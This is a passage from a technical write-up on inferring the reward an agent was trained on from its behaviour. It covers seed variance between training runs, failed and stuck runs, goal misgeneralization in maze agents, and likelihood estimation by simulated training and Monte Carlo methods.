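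A Boltzmann-rational model can account for the 5% slips in the near and far example. If training never failed, every agent trained on $R_N$ would go to N in 95% of episodes, and every agent trained on $R_F$ would go to F in 95%. The model would match these rates exactly with $\beta = 2.9$ under the first reward and 4.2 under the second. After twenty trips to N, both this model and the training-run likelihood would favour $R_N$ by $19^{20}$, or about $4 \times 10^{25}$, to one.

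That agreement is fragile, however. Suppose that one run in a thousand on $R_F$ gets stuck at N, while every run on $R_N$ succeeds. The odds from a single agent can then never exceed about a thousand to one, because that agent may be one that got stuck. Ignoring such rare failures does little harm after one or two episodes, when the evidence is still weak, but after 20 it makes the observer's odds too high by a factor of more than $10^{22}$. So whether $\beta$ is adequate depends on both how reliable the training is and how long the observer watches a single agent.

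### Learning errors in human choices

Researchers have measured how much of the apparent randomness in people's choices comes from learning. They use bandit tasks, in which a person repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward. In the usual model, the person updates an estimated value for each option without error and then chooses by a softmax rule, which is the Boltzmann formula applied to those estimates. A choice is called non-greedy if another option has a higher estimate. The usual model attributes all non-greedy choices to the softmax temperature, and researchers often interpret them as deliberate exploration.

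Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment that tested this interpretation. The payments from the options changed smoothly over time, so people had to keep learning. The researchers compared several models of learning, and the one that best matched people's behaviour added random error to each update of the estimated values, with larger errors on larger updates. This noise in learning accounted for most of the non-greedy choices. Brain activity and pupil dilation also predicted how much the learning varied from trial to trial, which is evidence that the noise was real and not just a convenient term in the model.

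An error in someone's estimates carries forward, unlike a slip in choosing. If their estimate for an option comes out too low after one payment, they will tend to avoid that option on the following trials too. Sanborn and colleagues describe this noise as becoming part of people's representations instead of affecting only a single response. A softmax temperature fitted to the choices will absorb these errors but treat them as independent.

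A single temperature can also hide changes that go in opposite directions. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* fits one parameter for noise in learning and another for randomness in choice. In one of its three conditions, people's choices were more variable but their learning was more precise than in the other two. An observer who fitted only a temperature would see the combined effect and could not separate the two changes.

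These experiments show that a temperature can in practice absorb errors from learning, but they give little indication of how large the problem is for trained agents. People in a bandit task are still learning, so new payments can correct an estimate that has drifted, whereas an agent with a frozen policy will keep repeating the same error.

Some human errors do repeat, though. Sanborn and colleagues describe a different task, in which people combined several visual cues to reach a decision and faced identical trials more than once. By comparing the repeats, the researchers separated errors that varied from errors that recurred, and found that about two-thirds of the noise came from random variation in people's inferences. The same test is easy to run on a frozen agent by returning it to the same state many times. It would show that the agent's errors persist, but the observer would still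 need other training runs to learn how often training on each reward produces them.

### Putting the noise on plans or policies

Other researchers have kept the planner but given its mistakes more structure. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models an agent that searches for a plan with limited effort, carries out part of it and then searches again. One poor plan can therefore explain a whole string of wrong moves, including backtracking and irreversible failures. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends this model to agents that may also confuse the goal with a similar one or take an action that was not in the plan. But an error in a plan can end when the agent plans again, while an error from training lasts as long as the policy.

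The Boltzmann policy distribution, which Laidlaw and Dragan proposed for people, comes closer to what a trained agent requires. In the notation used above, it is

$$P(\pi \mid R) \propto \mu(\pi)\, \exp\big(\beta\, J_R(\pi)\big)$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the return to expect from policy $\pi$ under reward $R$, and $\mu(\pi)$ is a base weight that the policy has before the reward comes into it. In their experiments, the base weight treats each state separately and favours policies that nearly always choose the same action there. The model draws a policy once, and all the agent's actions then follow from it, so the product over steps again sits inside an average.

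Laidlaw and Dragan's main test used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. On recordings of real people playing in three kitchen layouts, a Boltzmann-rational model predicted the next action no better than chance. The Boltzmann policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people. The Boltzmann-rational model did worse partly because players often stood still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out those moments, it improved but still did worse than the other two.

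In the near and far example, this approach removes most of the error. The calculation allows only the two kinds of policy described there, gives them equal base weights, and measures return per episode. Under $R_F$, a policy settled on N earns 0.335 on average and one settled on F earns 0.965. With $\beta = 2$, the formula gives the policy settled on N a probability of 22% under $R_F$ and 86% under $R_N$. After 20 trips to N, the odds for $R_N$ are therefore 3.9 to one, which is close to the correct 3.3 and far from trillions.

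The closeness is partly luck, since the shares depend only on returns. No single value of $\beta$ reproduces both the 30% of runs that get stuck under $R_F$ and the 98% of runs on $R_N$ that settle on N. Matching the 30% requires a $\beta$ of about 1.3, which would mean that only 77% of runs on $R_N$ settle on N. Matching the 98% requires a $\beta$ of about 4.3, which would put the stuck share under $R_F$ at 6% and the odds at 16 to one.

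The mismatch could be worse with more policies to choose from. Suppose $R_F$ also gave a reward of 0.3 at a third goal, hidden at the end of a long corridor. A policy that always went there would have about the same return as one stuck on N, so with equal base weights the two would be about equally probable. Real training would get stuck on N far more often, because the agent has to find a goal before it can get stuck on it. An observer could correct for this by adjusting the base weights, but only after finding out how often training ends at each goal.

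Laidlaw and Dragan designed the distribution to model people. They used reinforcement learning only to compute it, and the people they modelled had not been trained that way. They assumed that the reward was known and left reward inference to future work, although they expected a better model of behaviour to improve such inference. They also warn that their model, like the Boltzmann-rational one, may predict poorly when a person is very far from optimal. An agent stuck on N under $R_F$ earns about a third of the reward it could, so the warning applies to the runs that matter most here. For those runs, the observer needs to get the shares by running the training procedure itself on each candidate reward and counting where the agents end up.

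## Measuring how training runs with the same reward vary and fail

The examples above used invented figures for how often training produces each kind of policy. When researchers train many agents on the same reward and change only the random seed, they often find large differences between runs, sometimes even between agents that perform the task equally well.

### Training many agents on one reward

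To measure what share of training runs actually produces each goal, the observer trains as many agents as the budget allows with the same reward and training procedure, changing only the seed. They then freeze the agents and test them all in the same situations, since a difference between situations could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between agents. Some of these situations should lead agents with different candidate goals to act differently. CoinRun agents, for example, may behave alike until the coin is moved from its usual place at the end of the level.

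The observer should record behaviour as well as return. An agent that wanders and an agent that always walks to the wrong place can both get zero return, but only the second seems to have a goal.

How much runs appear to vary also depends on how long each episode can last. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) ran one algorithm on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, with different limits on the number of steps per episode. Short limits made the runs look better and more alike because they cap how badly a stuck agent can score.

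Some researchers summarise their runs by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters. It describes a typical run well, but if 5% of runs fail, it excludes all of them, and those are the runs an observer most needs to know about.

### Separating runs from episodes

Suppose the observer records whether a certain behaviour occurs in each episode, such as whether a mouse in a maze goes to the cheese. Let $Y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_\omega$ be the probability of that behaviour for the agent trained with seed $\omega$. The variance of $Y$ over all episodes of all runs has two parts:

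$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[p_\omega(1-p_\omega)\big]}_{\text{within runs}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\omega}(p_\omega)}_{\text{between runs}}$$

The within-run part is the unpredictability of a single agent from one episode to the next. The between-run part is the seed variance.

The observer never sees $p_\omega$ itself, only the rate $\hat p_k$ at which the behaviour occurred in $n$ episodes of run $k$. These observed rates would differ somewhat even if all the agents were identical, so the observer has to subtract the part due to chance. With $K$ runs, and $s^2$ for the sample variance of the observed rates, the estimate of the between-run variance is

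$$s^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n-1}$$

In an invented example, two procedures train a mouse on a reward for reaching cheese. In 80% of runs, procedure A produces a mouse that goes to the cheese in 90% of episodes. In the other 20% of runs, it produces a mouse that does so in only 10% of episodes. Every run of procedure B produces a mouse that goes to the cheese in 74% of episodes.

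| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that end at the cheese | 74% | 74% |
| Total variance | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Variance within runs | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| Variance between runs | 0.102 | 0 |
| Expected variance of observed rates, 5 episodes per run | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Expected variance of observed rates, 100 episodes per run | 0.103 | 0.002 |

As in the near and far example, the average rate does not determine the probability of a series of episodes from one agent. One mouse missing twenty times in a row is about 12 billion times more likely under A than under B.

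The last two rows show why the correction matters. Without it, the identical mice from procedure B would appear to differ by a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points with five episodes per run.

With a limited testing budget, it is usually better to test more runs than to test more episodes per run. Under procedure A, testing ten mice for 100 episodes each would give the average rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 32 points from testing one mouse for 1,000 episodes.

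The variance between runs can be split further. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to correct specific mistakes it made when operating websites. They combined different draws of training data with different random seeds on three tasks. Repeating the evaluation added almost no variance, and the seed accounted for at most 10%. The rest came from the data draw, which accounted for 48% on the hardest task, its highest share, and from differences between runs with the same data and seed.

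Reusing a seed number may therefore not reproduce a run. In the training-run likelihood, $\omega$ must represent everything random in training, including the draw of data and any randomness the seed number does not control. An observer who varied only the seed number could badly underestimate how much runs differ.

### What failed runs look like

Return measures how badly a run failed, but an observer of behaviour also needs to know what the failure looks like:

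| Result of the run | What an observer sees | What a planner model implies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned, with random behaviour | Aimless movement | A low $\beta$ and no particular goal |
| Nothing useful learned, with repetitive behaviour | The same useless action in every episode | A goal that this action serves |
| Stuck on a lesser reward | Reliable trips to the worse of two rewards | The lesser reward is the goal |
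| Collapse late in training | Whatever behaviour is left | Depends on that behaviour |
| Competent pursuit of a proxy | Skilled behaviour that misses the reward in new situations | The proxy is the goal |

An observer using a planner model would think an agent was trained on a different reward if it failed repetitively, got stuck on a lesser reward or pursued a proxy. Random behaviour is less misleading, because a low $\beta$ explains it under any reward.

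Patterson and colleagues saw several repetitive failures in agents trained with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. In Cliff World, where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, some agents got stuck in a corner in every episode. A small number learned to jump off the cliff at the start of every episode, even though this gave them a large negative reward. If we modelled these agents as planners, we could explain the jumping only by inferring a reward for jumping or for ending the episode quickly.

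A run that collapses late in training reaches a good policy and then loses it. An observer needs policies saved during training to distinguish it from a run that never learned. This distinction doesn't affect the likelihood of a frozen agent's behaviour, which depends only on where runs end. But late collapses make the share of runs ending in each outcome depend on when training stops, so an observer who simulates training too briefly could miss the collapses entirely.

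When a proxy earns nearly the best available return in training, as running right did in CoinRun, an agent that pursues it has not failed to optimise. Checking the training return would never reveal that the agent is pursuing the proxy.

In small worlds, an observer can find some of these failures exactly. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, studied agents on an 8×8 grid that are told which cell to reach and earn a reward only when they reach it. During testing, the agents always take the action they rate highest, so each cell leads to exactly one next cell. Drawing an arrow from each cell to the next maps the whole policy. From any starting cell, the arrows eventually lead to the goal, a different cell where the agent stays put, or a loop that it repeats forever.

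If most starting points lead to the same wrong cell, a planner model would identify that cell as the goal. If they lead to many different places, no single goal explains the behaviour well. Dash also found a warning sign that is quick to compute, the share of the goal's neighbouring cells from which the agent steps into the goal. If that share is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from any other cell. Goals with a share of one half or less nearly always had low success, and they made up about 93% of the low-success goals.

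### Equal skill and different preferences

A follow-up to the CoinRun paper provides the most detailed evidence on how preferences vary with the seed. In the original paper, Koch and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went to the gem, as if they had learned the goal's colour rather than its shape.

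In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) rebuilt the task in a simpler 5×5 maze, which cut a training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They trained more than 1,000 agents. In the main experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. The runs differed only in the seed, which set both the initial weights and the training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes.

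The measure of skill was how long an agent took to reach either object. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average, and a random one took 96. The measure of preference was how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object accidentally steps on the other first about 20% of the time, so 80% counted as a full preference.

In the original choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most stayed skilled. With 1,000 mazes per agent, chance adds less than 2 percentage points of noise to each agent's measured preference, so nearly all of the variation between agents is seed variance.

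This happens because the agents receive images as red, green and blue channels. A yellow pixel has high values in the red and green channels and none in the blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel and get the same training reward. An agent that relies on the green channel would tend to go to a green line, while one that relies on the red channel would go to the yellow gem.

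To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents with plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, although many had no strong preference. Their preference between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they favoured the yellow gem over the red line, so the choice of channel explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour.

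An observer of one of these agents might conclude that it was trained to find green things, and an observer of another that it was trained to find yellow ones, although both had the same reward.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly skilled. Another did worse than a random agent when both objects were lines of a single primary colour. The first agent's preference held over 1,000 mazes, so it was not a fluke of testing, although searching so many measurements is bound to turn up something unusual.

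### Returns with two peaks

Training runs can also differ widely in how often their agents succeed. Dash trained 20 agents with the same method, and their success rates ranged from 26% to 67%, with a mean of 44%. The tests covered every combination of start and goal and involved no randomness, so the whole range came from differences between runs.

In other cases the runs form separate groups. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, trained 250 DQN agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. About 70% of the returns clustered around 20, no better than random behaviour, and about 30% around 250. The mean of two such groups would be about 89, which describes almost none of the agents. (Each return is an average over the whole of training, so an agent that learned late would also score low.)

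The usual error bars don't show whether runs fall into separate groups. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows, however different the runs are. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends showing variation with tolerance intervals, which give a range that contains, for example, 90% of runs with 95% confidence. But even a tolerance interval can't show that no runs fall in the middle of its range, so plotting every run is safest.

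Language model training runs may form groups too. Sahu and Pandey found that about 30% of runs on their hardest task ended in a failure mode. The evidence that the results form two separate peaks is weak, since it comes from ten runs on one task and a statistical test gave $p = 0.07$.

*Why2Speak* trained a language model to decide when to speak in a group conversation, and measured how much the content of the model's written reasoning affected the decision. Three runs with a reward for correct decisions gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Three runs with a reward that also favoured dependence on the reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Results varied more between runs with the first reward, which span 0.18, than between the averages for the two rewards, which differ by about 0.06.

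Each of these six results was statistically significant when tested over the evaluation examples. This supports conclusions about each trained model, but not about the reward that produced it. Testing on more examples would only measure the same six models more precisely.

### When runs agree

Some studies find much less variation. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained agents to reach goals in four simulated tasks, using four algorithms and five seeds per setting. The mean variance in success between seeds was between 0.001 and 0.006, or a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points.

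However, these runs were not fully independent. Training had four phases, and after each one Töpperwien and colleagues restarted every run from the same checkpoint. In the final phase, the seeds changed only the order of the data and the choice of practice goals. All the agents also learned from a fixed dataset, so an agent could not get stuck by failing to explore. The figures are good evidence that the last phase of training added little variation, but they provide little evidence about how much agents trained separately from the beginning would differ.

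In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs under different rewards. One reward required a program to pass only the tests with small inputs, and another required it to pass all the tests. With three seeds per reward, models with 32 billion parameters solved 61.7% of problems under the lenient reward and 61.6% under the strict one. The standard deviations between seeds were only 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively.

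Models trained on the lenient and strict rewards had nearly identical scores, but their programs failed in different ways. On hard problems, 17.3% of programs ran out of time or memory under the lenient reward, compared with 8.7% under the strict one. Wrong answers and crashes together were less common under the lenient reward, at 37.5% compared with 49.0%. These differences were much larger than the variation between seeds, so an observer could make a good guess about which of the two rewards a model was trained on from how its programs fail, but not from its score.

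Agents from different training runs can score similarly but have different goals. In the maze experiments, most agents remained about equally quick to reach an object, but their preferences depended on the seed. Low variance in return is evidence of a stable goal only if the tests include situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour.

### Turning the measurements into a model

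Once the observer has sorted the runs by behaviour, they can write the training-run likelihood as a mixture of types:

$$P(D \mid R) = \sum_{z} w_z(R)\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \mid z, R}\Big[\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is a type of behaviour, such as "goes to the near goal" or "wanders", and $w_z(R)$ is the share of runs on reward $R$ that end in that type. The average is over policies of the same type, which still differ from one another. The between-run variance thus appears both in the weights and in the spread within each type, while the within-run variance comes from the randomness of each policy.

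The types should describe behaviour rather than return, and the observer should use the same list for every candidate reward. Including a type for behaviour that no run has shown yet also helps, because otherwise a rare agent, like the one that preferred the white gem, could have zero probability under the reward that produced it.

Results from Puddle World, where an agent has to reach a goal without crossing puddles, fit this kind of model well. In the benchmark study, Patterson and colleagues trained DQN agents with several step sizes, which set how far each update moves the network's weights. At every step size, the returns had peaks near −600 and −200, but with a smaller step size more runs ended up near −200. In the pole-balancing task, the shape of the distribution also changed. These experiments varied the training procedure but not the reward, so the observer still has to count the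 types separately for each candidate reward.

The number of runs needed depends on the rarest type that matters. If a type has a share $q$, the probability that $K$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-q)^K$. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the observer needs about $3/q$ runs:

| Share of runs | Chance that 3 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
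|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 3% | 9 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 299 |
| 1 in 512 | 99% | 98% | 1,533 |

The 5% row matches a case in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, where about 5% of DQN runs on Puddle World did very badly. Patterson and colleagues show that a sample of ten runs with no failures overestimates average performance and understates the uncertainty. They found that about 20 runs were enough to capture the variation in their example, but more than a third of samples of that size would contain no failures.

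*Why2Speak* and the coding study each used three runs per reward, which is too few to rule out a high failure rate. Even if none of the three fails, the true rate could be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Seeing a type once is also not enough to estimate its share. One agent in 512 is consistent with a true share between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. This matters because a small share can greatly affect the odds, as with the agents that settled on the far goal in the earlier example. Measuring a 5% share to within about a third of its value would take around 200 runs.

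In the simplified maze, 200 training runs would take about 130 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 8,000 hours in the original maze. A single run of the 32-billion-parameter coding model, in the version without tools, used 256 processors for about 44 hours, so 200 runs would take more than two million processor-hours for each candidate reward.

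## Estimating the likelihood by simulating training

An observer who knows the training procedure can estimate the training-run likelihood by running that procedure on each candidate reward and checking how well the resulting agents match the observed behaviour. The most direct method is to train many agents per reward. Because that takes a lot of compute, researchers have mostly trained one agent per goal, or a single agent that covers a whole range of rewards. These two methods can identify the goal of an agent that behaves almost optimally, but they do not measure how often training goes wrong.

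### Training several agents for each candidate

With a short list of candidate rewards, the observer can train $n$ agents on each, using a different seed every time. If $\pi_{R,k}$ is the policy from the $k$-th run on reward $R$, the estimate is

$$\hat P(D \mid R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\prod_{t} \pi_{R,k}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The observer computes the probability of all the observed actions under each trained policy, then averages these probabilities. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that estimates from many repetitions of the whole procedure would average out to the true likelihood, but any single estimate can be far off.

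In the near and far example, 30% of runs on $R_F$ get stuck at N. The probability that none of five runs on $R_F$ gets stuck is $0.7^5 = 0.17$. The table shows the odds an observer would then calculate after watching one agent go to N in all 20 episodes. For simplicity, it assumes that the observer already knows the likelihood under $R_N$.

| Runs on $R_F$ stuck at N, out of five | Chance of this result | Estimated odds for $R_N$ |
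|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | $4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 1 | 36% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 31% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 4 or 5 | 3% | 1.0 to 1.2 |

The correct odds are 3.3 to one. The top row is off by 25 orders of magnitude, and every other row is within a factor of four of the correct odds.

One simple correction is to add one imaginary run with each outcome, so that no failure counts as impossible. Zero stuck runs out of five then becomes one out of seven. If five runs on $R_N$ all settled on N, five out of five becomes six out of seven, and the odds are now six to one. The observer would get the same answer by treating every possible share as equally likely at the start and updating on the runs.

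The number of simulated runs limits how strong a conclusion the observer can draw. By the same arithmetic as before, if none of $n$ runs fails, the true failure rate could still be about $3/n$. After 100 runs on $R_F$ with none stuck at N, the true share that get stuck there could still be 3%, so seeing an agent always go to N justifies odds of only about 33 to one for $R_N$. Odds of 1,000 to one would require about 3,000 runs without a failure.

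Using the same seeds for every candidate reward removes some of the noise. If the coin was always at the end of the level in training, the coin reward and the end-of-level reward produce identical agents from the same seed, so the estimated odds are exactly even, as they should be. With different seeds, eight of ten agents might run past a coin under one reward and six of ten under the other, and the observer would report odds of 1.3 to one that are due to chance. (This works only if the seed fully determines the run.)

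The estimate is also more precise if most of the runs use rewards that produce the observed behaviour less often. Nearly every run on $R_N$ settles on N, so a few runs are enough to estimate that share well, but estimating the 30% share under $R_F$ takes many more. With 100 runs in total, the most precise split is about 9 on $R_N$ and 91 on $R_F$. This gives the estimated odds a standard error of about 17%, compared with 22% for an equal split. The observer does not know the shares in advance, but can estimate them roughly from a small first batch and divide the remaining runs accordingly.

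Long observations cause a different problem. Suppose two simulated agents both go to N, but one gives each observed action a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.93. After 1,000 actions, the first agent's product is about 1.7 billion times larger, so it accounts for almost the whole average. An observer who had trained 100 agents could end up relying on one of them. The effective number of runs gives a warning of this:

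$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k w_k\big)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

Here $w_k$ is the product for run $k$. The result equals $n$ if all the runs fit equally well and falls towards one if a single run has almost all the weight. When it is low, the observer can compare summaries of behaviour, such as which goal the agent reached, instead of every action.

### One learned agent per goal

In the goal-recognition method described earlier, Amado and colleagues train only one Q-learner per candidate goal. Each learner trains for 500 episodes and receives a reward of 100 for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise.

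They tried several measures of the distance between the observed actions and each goal's table of action values. One adds up the table's values for the observed actions, so a higher total means a better match. The others first turn the table into a policy by dividing each action's value by the sum of all the values in that state. One of these uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare this policy with one that always takes the observed action. Another measure, the divergence point, is the first step at which the goal's policy gives the observed action a probability of 10% or less.

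They tested the method on stacking blocks, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and moving around a grid, with ten problems per task and four similar goals per problem. The table gives F-scores averaged over the three tasks. An F-score of 1 means the method always selected the right goal and no others.

| What the observer saw | KL divergence | Sum of values | Divergence point | Planner-based method |
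|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the actions | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 10% of the actions | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| All the actions, with a short detour | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Half the actions, with a short detour | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The planner-based method did badly with few observations largely because it often ranked several goals equally. The KL measure was best in most conditions, but its performance dropped most when the observer saw only half of a route that included a detour.

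Because a planner generated all the behaviour, these results do not show how well the method handles an agent whose training has failed. For such an agent, using one table per goal amounts to the estimate above with $n = 1$. In the near and far example, the correct odds are 3.3 to one for $R_N$, but a single run on $R_F$ can't give them. The run has a 70% chance of settling on F, which would give odds of about $10^{25}$ to one for $R_N$, and a 30% chance of getting stuck at N, which would usually give even odds.

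The seed seems to matter. Amado and colleagues found that good tables often differed from poor ones mainly in whether the learner had happened to reach the goal even once during training. Once it had, the table could produce an optimal route. Whether a learner reaches the goal in 500 episodes depends partly on its exploratory moves, so a second run could give a different table.

The paper's distances also aren't likelihoods. Its KL measure adds $p \ln p$ for each observed action, where $p$ is the action's probability under the goal's policy. This term is lowest at $p \approx 0.37$, not at 1, so a goal that makes the observed actions almost certain can have a larger distance than one that makes them only moderately probable. To get a training-run likelihood, an observer would instead multiply the action probabilities under each of several tables per goal, then average the products.

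*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns a policy for each goal from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of agents heading for that goal. The simplest version learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Two other versions train a policy until a second network has trouble distinguishing its behaviour from the demonstrations. To recognise a new agent's goal, the observer compares the actions each policy predicts with the actions the agent took.

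This can capture habits that a reward does not explain. In one experiment, two goals lay in different corners of a 9×9 grid. The demonstrators always went north then east to reach one, and east then south to reach the other, although other routes were just as short. Given 20% to 40% of a route, all three versions of GRAIL recognised the goal perfectly, while the Q-learning method had F-scores of about 0.3 to 0.5.

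The advantage was smaller in other tests. When the agents made pointless turns and the observer saw 10% of the route, the best version scored 0.47 with six possible goals, compared with 0.31 for Q-learning. With only two possible goals, Q-learning did slightly better. It also did better when the agents took the shortest route and there were two or four goals.

Demonstrations from trained agents would include the failures of their real training, even ones the observer could not simulate. However, GRAIL learns a single policy per goal from all the demonstrators combined. If 30% of agents trained on $R_F$ always go to N and 70% always go to F, a policy that matched their combined behaviour would go to N in about 30% of episodes. An observer who used that policy to evaluate 20 episodes from one agent would make the same pooling error that earlier gave odds of billions to one. Learning a separate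 policy from each demonstrator would avoid this. Elhadad and colleagues averaged their reported scores over ten seeds, but did not average the likelihood.

Shamir, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODGR* that training even one agent per goal becomes impractical when there are many goals or the list keeps changing. They train agents for a few base goals, then combine those agents' tables into one for each new goal, giving more weight to base goals that are similar to it. They present this as a proof of concept for simple navigation without obstacles. A combined table can show how a competent agent would head for the new goal, but it can't show how training on that goal might fail, because no agent was trained on it.

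### Searching a continuous range of rewards

Some reward parameters, such as the penalty for walking through a swamp, can take any value. The observer can't train agents on every value and has to choose which ones to try.

A common tool for this is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one candidate reward to another and, in the long run, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step it proposes a new reward $R'$. If a move from $R$ to $R'$ is as likely to be proposed as the reverse, it accepts the new reward with probability

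$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{P(D \mid R')\,P(R')}{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}\right)$$

The observer can only estimate these likelihoods. *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations* (Andrieu and Roberts, 2009) shows that the Markov chain can still target the exact posterior, as long as the estimates are unbiased and never negative and the chain keeps its estimate for the current reward until it accepts a new reward.

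To see why this works, treat each position in the chain as a reward together with the seeds $u$ behind its estimate. The chain visits each such pair in proportion to $P(R)\,p(u)\,\hat P(D \mid R, u)$. Adding up over all possible seeds gives

$$P(R)\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[\hat P(D \mid R,u)\big] = P(R)\,P(D \mid R)$$

which is proportional to the posterior. The errors in individual estimates cancel because the estimate is unbiased.

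Even one training run per proposal is enough. In the near and far example, suppose the prior odds are even and the chain always proposes the other reward. When it is at $R_N$, it moves to $R_F$ only if the new run gets stuck at N, which happens 30% of the time. When it is at $R_F$, it moves to $R_N$ if the new run settles on N, which happens 98% of the time. In the long run the moves in each direction must balance, so the chain spends $0.98/(0.98+0.30) = 0.77$ of its time at $R_N$, which is the correct posterior probability.

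Every step requires at least one new training run, and a chain may need thousands of steps. If the likelihood estimate for a reward happens to be much too high, the chain can also stay at that reward for a long time.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, reduce the number of runs with a surrogate, which is a cheap statistical model that predicts the result at parameter values nobody has tried. They designed the method for observers who see only a summary of the behaviour. For instance, an observer might know how long someone's commute takes and want to infer what scenery they like. The algorithm repeats these steps:

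1. Choose a parameter value that looks promising or is still uncertain.
2. Train a reinforcement-learning agent with that value.
3. Simulate episodes with the trained agent.
4. Summarise the simulated behaviour and measure how much it differs from the observed summaries.
5. Add the result to the data and update the surrogate.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and its uncertainty at every parameter value. When there is a formula for the probability of a summary, the algorithm can use the simulated episodes to estimate the likelihood directly. Otherwise it uses approximate Bayesian computation, which replaces the likelihood with the probability that a simulated summary comes within some distance of the observed one.

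Approximate Bayesian computation can average over seeds if the observer trains a new agent for every simulated data set. Each agent produces as many episodes as the observer watched, and the observer accepts the run if the summary of its episodes is close enough to that of the observed episodes. In the near and far example, 35% of runs on $R_N$ and 11% of runs on $R_F$ would match the observed 20 trips to N exactly, which gives the correct odds of 3.3 to one. Accepting 19 trips as well raises these shares to 72% and 22% without changing the odds, so the observer gets more matches from the same number of training runs.

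Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used the method differently. They defined the problem as explaining optimal behaviour, so for each parameter value they trained a policy once and treated the result as optimal.

The researchers first tested the approach on a grid with different types of terrain, each carrying an unknown penalty. An agent started at the edge and walked to a goal in the centre. The observer saw only where it started and how many steps it took. On 9×9 and 11×11 grids, the researchers could calculate the likelihood exactly by summing over every possible path. Over 30 repetitions, the approximate methods recovered the penalties about as accurately as the exact calculation. The approximate methods also worked on larger grids, where the exact calculation was not feasible.

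In one example, the observer could identify the ratio of two penalties but was unsure of their overall size. A single best estimate would have hidden this uncertainty, which is one reason for calculating a full posterior.

A second test concerned people looking for an item in a drop-down menu. Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, had already fitted a model of this task, in which an agent learns where to look and loses reward for the time it spends. They estimated from the time people took to click that each look lasts 244 milliseconds, compared with the 400 that an earlier study had assumed. With this estimate, the model's average predicted time fell from 1.49 seconds to 0.93, close to the 0.92 that people took.

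Despite this close match, the model took about four to six times as long as people did to detect that the item was missing from the menu. Good agreement on one summary is therefore weak evidence for the model, and the observer should check behaviour that was not used in the fitting.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski later inferred three parameters, and compared the model with people separately for menus with and without the item. Their best estimates were 260 milliseconds per look, a delay of 50 milliseconds for selecting an item, and an 80% chance of remembering the whole menu. The model predicted 430 milliseconds when the item was missing, compared with 470 for people, and 980 when it was present, compared with 970. Its predictions were less accurate for the number of eye movements, which was not used in the fitting. It predicted 3.1 when the item was present, and people made 2.2.

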